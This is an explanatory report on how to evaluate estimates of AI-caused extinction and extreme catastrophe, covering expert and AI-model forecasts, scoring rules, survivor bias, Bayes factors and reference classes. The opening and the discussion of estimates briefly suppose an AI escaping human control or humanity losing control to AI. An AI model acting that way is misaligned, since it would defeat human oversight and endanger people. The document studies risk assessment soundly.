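# How to Judge Estimates of Extinction and Extreme-Catastrophe Risk That Can Never Be Scored

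## The estimates in dispute and how forecasts are normally scored

Estimates of catastrophic risk are probabilities of events that would kill a large part or all of humanity, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing such events needs to know which estimates to believe. A good way to judge ordinary forecasts is to wait and compare them with what happens. This method works badly for catastrophes and not at all for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of extinction.

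In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict, asked four leading AI models how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population by the end of 2050. Their median answer was 6%. A panel of human experts had answered 2% to a similar question from the institute in May and June. Both figures appear in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so the four-percentage-point gap amounts to at least 32 million expected deaths.

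The 6% is less solid than it looks. The four models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the lowest was below the human figure. Their answer also changes over time. The models repeat the exercise every week, each doing its own research, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives a reading below 5% for the same date.

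### How widely public estimates differ

Individuals have published much higher numbers, often for a different event. On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) quotes the post. His estimate is for extinction by about 2036.

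A year earlier, on 17 September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he was answering a question about p(doom), shorthand for the probability that AI causes some sort of doom. His reported answer set no deadline and did not say what would count as going badly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which writes forecasting questions professionally, nevertheless cites it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, a much stronger claim.

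In May and June 2026, the human experts gave a much lower near-term figure, a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The 25%, "more than 10%" and 0.3% estimates aren't directly comparable, because they differ in event and deadline. Still, extinction would also kill more than a tenth of humanity, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2050 above 10% too, and therefore disagrees with both the AI models and the experts. Amodei's 25% can't be compared with the others until someone specifies what outcome it refers to.

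Estimates from other well-known figures widen the range further. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Scribner gives no number for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, only his remark that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner also notes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Some of these numbers may not be forecasts in the usual sense. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI laboratory can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

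### The panel behind the 2%

The human figure is better sourced than most of these. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they looked for people a policymaker would be likely to consult. Over the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees and 68 economists. The same surveys went to 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy on short-range questions, and to about 1,400 members of the American public.

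Who agrees to answer can skew a panel like this. People with ties to effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement in which many work on existential risk, made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who replied. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, which barely changed the results. That is somewhat reassuring, but the first three surveys covered topics such as electricity use and benchmark scores. Effective altruists may well differ more sharply from other experts on a question about mass death.

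The catastrophe questions were in the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than a tenth of the people alive at its start. The AI version also requires that AI directly caused the deaths. The experts gave the AI version a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They gave a catastrophe from any cause a 4.2% chance by 2050 and 10% by 2100. LEAP normally reports the median expert forecast, which can hide considerable disagreement. On the earlier questions where experts could state a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

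### Scoring a single forecast

None of this would matter much if we could check which forecasters had been right. For most subjects we can, and the method is simple enough to show with one day's weather forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Before anyone can score the forecast, the forecaster and the judge need to agree on what counts as rain, which gauge will measure it and by what hour it must fall. The question resolves when the outcome is known and agreed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built a research programme on this method, which Harford sums up as pinning the forecast to something objective, setting a deadline and waiting.

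The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every day scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, our forecaster's penalty is 0.51 if it rains and 1.74 if it stays dry. The units are bits of information. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the score measures how much one learns from the event, and that one learns more from an event that seemed unlikely. The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes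 differently. If a forecaster gives rain a 99% chance and the day is dry, the Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and the logarithmic score is 6.6. Had the forecast been 100%, the Brier score would be 1 and the logarithmic score infinite. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

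Why these formulas and not something simpler? The reason is that forecasters can game many of the simpler ones. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *p* but considers announcing some other number *x*. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected Brier score is

(*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. The first is the price of misreporting, and it vanishes only when *x* equals *p*. With a belief of 70%, honesty has an expected score of 0.21, announcing 90% raises it to 0.25, and announcing certainty raises it to 0.30. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true probability. (Statisticians call this strict propriety, and use "proper" alone for rules under which honesty may merely tie for best.)

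The linear score, by contrast, is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. *Forecasting* (2020) lists it as not proper but still common. Our forecaster can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest 70%, but 0.70 from pretending to be certain, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A cruder rule marks only whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. That rule doesn't penalize honesty, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that it cannot distinguish two forecasts on the same side of the threshold. Forecasts of 6% and 2% would get the same mark whatever happened.

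LEAP pays accuracy prizes based on proper scoring rules for this reason. But the incentive depends on someone eventually computing a score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey, which is too short for any outcome from 2050 to settle a prize.

### Calibration and what a track record is worth

One day's score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a 70% forecast of rain may have been a good one even if the day stayed dry. Over many days, a forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and about 90% of the days given a 90% chance.

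A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without having any skill. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. A better forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the others, and is also perfectly calibrated because it rains that often in each group. The first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.09, where lower is better, so it is worth computing the score as well as checking calibration.

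Large collections of forecasts show good calibration overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years, in which events happened at roughly the rates forecast. The analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which examines the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, likewise finds that calibration varies with the subject and the time left before the outcome. Good calibration overall is therefore only weak evidence of good calibration on any one topic.

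A track record justifies trust only if it covers many outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days will still see five or fewer wet days about 15% of the time, so ten days are too few to tell a good forecaster from one who merely sounds plausible. If only five hundred of a thousand such days were wet, that would be strong evidence of poor calibration. The outcomes also need to arrive soon, while the forecaster can still learn from them and other people can still decide whether to listen. Superforecasters meet both conditions. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that their advantage lasted across several years of geopolitical questions.

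The past questions must also resemble the next one. This condition is the easiest to forget, because people tend to credit a good record to the forecaster rather than to the kind of question. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older and much-admired set of predictions about AI by a single person. The technical predictions held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. AI forecasters face a similar problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but treats how far that success declines on other kinds of question as an open problem. A question about a catastrophe in 2050 is very different from a traditional one.

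### Extinction, existential catastrophe and extreme catastrophe

How badly normal scoring fails depends on the event, and the public debate runs together three that need separate names.

Hubinger's estimate is of *extinction risk*, the chance that every human dies. If that happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast or credit the forecaster.

An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects that some people may survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Survivors of such a loss could score a forecast only if they agreed that the loss was permanent, and it is hard to see what they could observe within a lifetime that would settle this. Forecasters still use the term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about AI and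 worked through the question together. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

In this report, an *extreme catastrophe* kills at least 10% of humanity but leaves survivors, who could count the dead and, with more difficulty, establish whether AI was the cause. The 6% and 2% estimates are mainly about this kind of event, though human extinction would also satisfy the wording of both questions. Both estimates can therefore be checked, but only against a single outcome, and not until 2050 unless the catastrophe happens sooner.

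A reader who has to choose between 6% and 2% before then needs other checks, and it makes sense to apply them in this order. The first is whether the two numbers answer the same question, since they may not conflict if they don't. The second is whether each set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability. The third is how far humanity's long record of survival supports the lower number, given that only survivors can consult that record. The fourth is the model or argument behind each estimate, and the fifth is how the same forecasters did on questions that have resolved. The last is peer-based scoring, which rewards a forecast by comparing it with other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to use.

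## Why no score can settle which estimate is right

All six checks are substitutes for a score. We wouldn't need them if a better scoring rule or a longer wait could show which estimate is right, and this section explains why neither can.

### Extinction leaves only survival to score

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *r* that humanity will go extinct by some date. If humanity survives, the forecast's Brier score is *r*². If humanity dies out, the score would be (1 − *r*)², but nobody would be left to calculate it. Every score that anyone ever calculates is therefore *r*². A forecast of 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, would score 0.01, a forecast of 1% would score 0.0001, and a forecast of zero would get a perfect score of 0.

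The same thing would happen with real estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports the results of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If people are still around in 2101, the experts will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters about 0.00001, so the superforecasters will win however good the experts' reasons were.

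This destroys the property that makes the Brier score worth using. When both outcomes count, the forecaster's expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²,

which is lowest when *r* equals *p*, just as with the rain. Take away the extinction term and only (1 − *p*)*r*² remains. The forecaster can't change 1 − *p*, and *r*² keeps falling until *r* reaches zero. Even someone who is 90% sure that humanity will die out gets the best expected score by reporting no risk at all. So a proper scoring rule stops being proper when only survivors apply it.

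Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help. The same essay argues that this score pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. That may be true of rare events with survivors, but nobody would be left to impose the penalty after an extinction, so forecasters have an incentive to choose the bottom of their range instead.

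No scoring rule can reveal what a forecaster believes about the risk of extinction. If survival is the only outcome that anyone can score, the score is a function of the reported number alone, *f*(*r*). A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is *p* has an expected score of (1 − *p*)*f*(*r*), and the report that minimizes it is the same for every *p* below 1. If *f* is lowest at 5%, for example, optimists and pessimists will both report 5%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a proposal by some scholars to penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because they consider underestimating the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters would lose credibility, and that policymakers should allow for the stakes after they receive an unbiased forecast. For extinction, a more basic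 objection is that such a rule would change what forecasters report without revealing what they believe.

The proof is a special case of a result that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome changes the forecaster's best report from the true distribution to that distribution multiplied by the same weights and rescaled to sum to one. If extinction has a weight of zero and survival a weight of one, the best report assigns all the probability to survival.

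Lerch and colleagues considered the opposite selection. The public tends to look back at forecasts only after a disaster, which makes always predicting calamity the best strategy. Their simulation compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecasts, for a quantity that mostly lies between −2 and 2. Over all 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large, at 6.96 against 0.67. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller, at 1.61 against the ideal forecaster's 2.12.

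Both kinds of selection could distort a comparison of the 6% and 2% estimates. If AI kills a tenth of humanity in 2041, survivors will remember who warned them, but if no such catastrophe happens by 2050, few people will check the forecasts. Some of the catastrophes these estimates cover would also leave no survivors. If one in five of them would kill everyone, a forecaster who believes 6% and cares only about scores that survivors can calculate should report 4.9%.

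*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability stated, never by the outcome. An evaluator would, for example, collect all the 6% forecasts and count how many of the events occurred. This is the right method for forecasts of rain and recessions, but it fails for extinction because every group that anyone ever examines will contain no extinctions, whatever probability the forecasters gave.

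An automated system that outlived humanity could record a score of (1 − *r*)² after extinction, which in theory would make the Brier score proper again. Some existing questions need such a system. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022) has a forecast of 40% and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 3001. No person could ever record the answer to a companion question about when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300.

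But the ledger couldn't bring a human forecaster a prize or a better reputation, so it would change their behaviour only if they cared, while alive, about a score that no human would ever read. Surviving AI systems might learn from it which forecasting methods to trust. It wouldn't help a reader choose between two estimates today, because living readers can only ever see the entries that record survival.

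### One outcome barely separates 6% from 2%

Suppose the catastrophe would leave people alive to check the running pair. If 2050 ends without it, the human experts win, with a score of 0.02² = 0.0004 against the AI panel's 0.06² = 0.0036. If it happens, the panel wins, with 0.8836 against the experts' 0.9604.

Neither outcome would be strong evidence for which estimate is right. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one estimate than under another, measures how far the observation should shift a reader's view. The probability of reaching 2050 without a catastrophe is 0.98 on the experts' estimate and 0.94 on the panel's, so that outcome would give a Bayes factor of 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04, in favour of the experts. A reader who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would then give the experts' estimate a 51% chance and the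 panel's 49%. A catastrophe would give a Bayes factor of 0.06/0.02 = 3 in favour of the panel, and the same reader would then give the panel's estimate a 75% chance and the experts' 25%.

The logarithmic score measures the same thing in different units. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores on one outcome is the logarithm of this ratio. For the running pair, the difference is 0.06 bits if 2050 is safe and 1.58 bits if it isn't.

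The result is also likely to favour the wrong side. Even if the panel is exactly right that the chance is 6%, there is a 94% chance that the period ends safely and the experts get the better score. A proper scoring rule guarantees the panel an advantage only on average, and here that advantage is 0.0016 on the Brier score. Using Serafini and colleagues' formula for the variance of a score difference, the standard deviation is about 0.019, twelve times as large.

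The choice of scoring rule also matters at such low probabilities. Serafini and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. So if the true chance is 2%, somebody who calls the catastrophe impossible can expect a better Brier score than the panel, which forecast 6%. Under the logarithmic score, the same person risks an infinite penalty. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic rules for existential risk partly for this reason. Logarithmic rules would make the penalties more sensible, but they couldn't extract more information from a single outcome.

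Asking the question afresh every year from 2027 to 2050 gives 24 results instead of one, and some of the evidence arrives earlier, but the total amount of evidence does not change. If the risk is spread evenly, 6% over the whole period is about 0.26% a year and 2% is about 0.08%. Each safe year then has a Bayes factor of roughly 1.002 in favour of the lower estimate. The product of all 24 is 1.04, the same as for the single question.

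### How many trials would be enough

More evidence would have to come from more trials, each a fresh period with the same risk, independent of the others. It is easy to work out how many. Take natural logarithms, so that Bayes factors add up instead of multiplying. Every catastrophe adds ln 3 = 1.0986 in favour of 6%, and every safe period subtracts ln(0.98/0.94) = 0.0417. If 6% is the true probability, the average gain per trial is

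0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267.

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20 = 2.996. If 6% is true, the average gain in favour of 6% is 0.0267 per trial, so reaching those odds takes about 112 trials. If 2% is true, the average gain in favour of 2% is 0.98 × 0.0417 − 0.02 × 1.0986 = 0.0189 per trial, so it takes about 160. Both counts are averages, so if 6% is true, 112 trials would reach odds of 20 to 1 only about half the time.

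| Estimates compared | Trials needed if the higher is true | Trials needed if the lower is true |
|---|---|---|
| 6% and 2% | about 110 | about 160 |
| 1% and 0.1% | about 210 | about 445 |

The second pair needs more trials even though its two estimates differ by a factor of ten. At such low probabilities, nearly every trial is uneventful, and an uneventful trial provides very little evidence about which estimate is right.

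For the running pair, each trial lasts about 24 years, so 110 trials would take some 2,700 years and 160 would take 3,800. Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that technology and precautions stay as they are in 2026 and that humanity returns to full strength after each catastrophe. A better statistical test wouldn't shorten the wait much. Lerch and colleagues draw on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, which shows that among all tests with a given rate of false alarms, the one based on the ratio of the two probabilities is the most likely to detect a true alternative.

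*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reaches far larger numbers with a different method. Its example has two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports every probability accurately, while the other raises anything below 1% to 1%. Each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. The essay concludes that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

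That conclusion is too strong. In the thought experiment, only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, and the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions outweighs the difference between them. If both forecasters instead answered the same 300 independent questions about rare events, one saying 1% every time and the other one in a million, and nothing happened, the odds would be 20 to 1 in favour of the lower number. Earthquake forecasters do roughly this when they divide a region into cells a tenth of a degree across and ask whether each will have an earthquake within, say, five years. The event is rare in any one cell, but there are many cells to test, whereas an AI catastrophe by 2050 provides only one case.

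### What "right" means for an event that happens once

Whether other events could count as further trials depends on what a probability of 6% is supposed to describe.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines a set of forecasts as calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. For a set containing only the 6% forecast about 2050, the probabilities add up to 0.06, but the number of events will be either 0 or 1. By this definition, a forecast of a single event can be calibrated only if it is 0% or 100%, so if 6% is right, it must be right in some other sense.

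On one view, a probability is a *frequency*, the share of similar cases in which the event happens. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The number appears to come from a genetics company, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. It is right or wrong about that group in an obvious sense, but it is much less clear whether it was also right about Jolie.

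On this view, a 6% estimate for 2050 could be right only if the catastrophe belonged to a group of events. Some people supply such a group by imagining history rerun many times from today, with a catastrophe in six of every hundred reruns. Dawid accepts that this picture can help someone grasp a number, but calls the idea behind it "closer to science fiction than to real science", because nobody can observe a second history.

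Other philosophers hold that probability is a *physical chance*, a tendency in the situation itself, just as arsenic has a tendency to kill whether or not anyone swallows it. If they are right, there is a fact about how likely the catastrophe is, and at most one of the two estimates matches it. This is probably what most people have in mind when they ask which number is right. But that fact is hard to find out. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that anyone who learns the chance of an event should adopt it as their own degree of belief, but as Dawid notes, this principle gives no guidance on how to estimate the chance of a single event. The only evidence will be one outcome, with a Bayes factor of 1.04 or 3.

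Even in a casino, the chance of an outcome may depend on what the observer measures. Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and used it successfully in casinos.

The third interpretation treats probability as a *degree of belief*, usually defined by the odds at which a person would bet. If the AI panel and the human experts have different information, 6% can be a reasonable belief for the panel and 2% for the experts. After the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama described the odds that bin Laden was in the building as 55 to 45. Bin Laden was there, so an adviser who had said 90% would have scored better than one who had said 55%, but 90% wasn't necessarily the more reasonable belief given the evidence available before the raid.

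A reader with this view can still ask which estimate to adopt. Dawid defines an expert, relative to a given person, as someone who started with the same overall beliefs and has since observed more. It makes sense for that person to adopt such an expert's probability. But the definition is hard to meet, because the two must have agreed about everything before the new evidence arrived, and people who argue about AI often disagree about much else. Using several experts is harder still, because the right way to combine their probabilities depends on how much of their information they share.

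Höltgen looks for what underlies all three. He argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which simplifies the situation and turns the simplified version into a number. He judges a method by whether it is useful, and proves that it is when its forecasts are calibrated on sets of events that the user cares about equally. Over such a set, choosing the option with the highest expected value gives the best total result. This is a good defence of acting on rain forecasts, because one soaking is much like another and the errors average out. It gives little support for acting on estimates of a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people, because readers will make hardly any other decisions with comparable stakes, and there may be no later successes to make up for a mistake.

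### No agreed class of similar cases

Every attempt to supply the missing trials faces the *reference class problem*. A single event belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and nothing about the event determines which group to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this problem with a well-known puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% if he counts as a Scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. The most specific group, Canadian former Boy Scouts, contains only Alfred, so there is no data for it.

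Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem isn't limited to people who define probability as frequency. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), which defends the frequency view, summarizes the position as saying that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem. The best we can hope for is an account of what makes one class the correct one, and we would still often lack the information to apply it. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which past cases to base that belief on.

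Roth and Tolbert describe a way to reduce disagreement between models that make many predictions. Suppose two models disagree about the risk to many hospital patients. Researchers can take the patients for whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second, and compare the predictions with what happened to them. At least one model must be wrong on average for that group, so the researchers correct it and repeat. In Roth and Tolbert's worked example, about 34,000 data points are enough to bring two models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, and each correction also improves accuracy. Two models therefore can't keep disagreeing widely while both fit the data. But Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that the procedure can't settle an individual probability. It needs a large group of disputed cases, and a forecast for 2050 provides only one.

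*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists animal extinctions, earlier transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths as possible reference classes. It rejects all of them because none gives us information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The essay concedes that ordinary forecasting has the same problem to a lesser degree. Car insurers also have to choose which drivers to compare, but their estimates might vary by only 20% or so depending on the choice.

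Plenty of data may not be enough either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a pattern that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to the death of all humanity. This gave a chance of three in a billion over the next 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The observed attacks covered about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation needed seven more. A similar estimate based on deaths from AI would probably be tiny too, but it would reflect past AI systems.

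The forecasters' other predictions could reasonably serve as the class, since the AI models and the human experts both answer many questions that resolve sooner. But the reader still has to judge which of those questions are enough like questions about a catastrophe in 2050.

### How far "never" holds

Estimates of extinction risk can literally never be scored. Whether continued survival is still evidence about the risk is a separate dispute, over how to account for the fact that only survivors can observe it.

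If a catastrophe would leave survivors, people can eventually score estimates of its risk, but too late for the decisions that depend on them. The running pair of estimates can be scored after 2050, but decisions such as how much to spend on prevention have to be made before then. Karger and colleagues note that the most policy-relevant questions may take decades to resolve, and that by then "we may have dallied too long."

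## Check that the estimates answer the same question and agree with themselves

A reader can make the first two checks without knowing the outcome. The first is to compare the questions the forecasters answered, and the second is to test whether each forecaster's numbers are consistent with one another.

### Three estimates of serious harm from AI

In 2026 two groups of experts published three estimates that look hard to reconcile. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. They gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is the lower of the two figures in this report's running example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the third estimate, from a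 Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The panel of 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk.

| Answer | What has to happen | Deadline | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (LEAP) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Median |
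| 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas (Saeri and colleagues) | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2030 | Mean |
| 2% (LEAP) | More than 10% of people die within five years, with AI as the direct cause | 2050 | Median |

The same panel gave both the 62% and the 2% answers in the same survey, so the gap between them involves no disagreement about AI. The 2% answer is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is about 16 million times the 50 deaths in the 62% question. The 62% question could also be met through financial damage, and the 2% question could not.

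The Delphi threshold is easier to reach than "1 million deaths" suggests. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial part at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even a $100 billion loss is plausible. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the LEAP experts expect about $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. The Delphi experts could also count harms with no price, such as the global collapse of democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", but a $100 billion loss would meet the study's threshold even if nobody died.

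Different thresholds don't fully explain the disagreement, though. The LEAP experts also gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. This implies a probability of roughly 0.62 × 0.25 = 16% by 2031. A disaster that kills a million people or costs more than $100 billion would normally meet LEAP's lower threshold too, so it should be less likely than 16%. Yet the Delphi panel gave 21.5% for one risk area alone, AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

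Several features of the study raise its figure, including its counting of intangible harms. The 21.5% is for a scenario in which nobody takes further precautions specific to AI, and it falls to 12% if governments and companies make cost-effective efforts. The experts rated only the areas they worked in, where they may be especially worried. The study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Delphi and LEAP experts may still disagree to some extent, but measuring that would require asking both panels the same question.

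Adding up the estimates for the 18 areas would also be a mistake. If the areas were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the experts were picturing the same few disasters under several headings, that chance could be little more than the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

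### The wording behind the 6% and the 2%

The questions behind the two estimates in the running example match much more closely. The AI models' question was about deaths with AI as the "proximate cause," according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The human experts' question covered only deaths directly caused by AI within a single five-year period.

Two differences could matter. The five-year window excludes a slow catastrophe, such as a series of famines that kills a tenth of humanity over fifteen years. The words "proximate" and "direct" may also lead forecasters to classify the same disaster differently. If a faulty AI warning system reports an incoming attack and a government launches nuclear missiles in response, one forecaster might attribute the deaths to AI and another to the people who ordered the launch.

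Both panels also forecast catastrophes from any cause, which gives a rough test of whether wording explains the gap. The AI panel put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 8.5%, and the human experts put it at 4.2%. Subtracting the AI catastrophes leaves 2.5% for the AI panel and 2.2% for the experts. If the AI panel had only classified more of the same disasters as caused by AI, the two totals would match. If it had used a looser definition of mass death, its figure for other causes should be well above the experts' figure. Neither is true, so nearly all of the gap seems to come from the AI panel's higher estimate of the danger from AI itself.

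This test is only approximate because it subtracts one median from another. The AI models' estimates may also include AI catastrophes that unfold over more than five years, and the models answered about three months later, with more recent news. Even so, wording seems unlikely to account for most of a threefold difference.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

Even when a question is precisely defined, its form can affect the answer. In a public survey linked to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 30 million, roughly 1.5 million times lower. Grace and colleagues describe the experiment as one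 about risks from AI, but these two figures are for extinction from any cause.

This experiment doesn't show which number was closer to what people believed, or whether they had a definite belief at all. The researchers also changed the examples and the format at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suggested that 0.1% feels low while "1 in a thousand" feels high, although they are the same probability. Another proposed separating the two effects by giving some people rare events as percentages and others common events as odds.

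An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought experts would be less affected, because most of them had already formed views on the topic and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much smaller the effect would be. A reader replied that even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude, rather than six, would transform the estimates. A thousandfold drop would turn the experts' 2% into 1 in 50,000. The gap between 6% and 2% might remain if both numbers fell by the same factor, but the case for acting on either would look very different.

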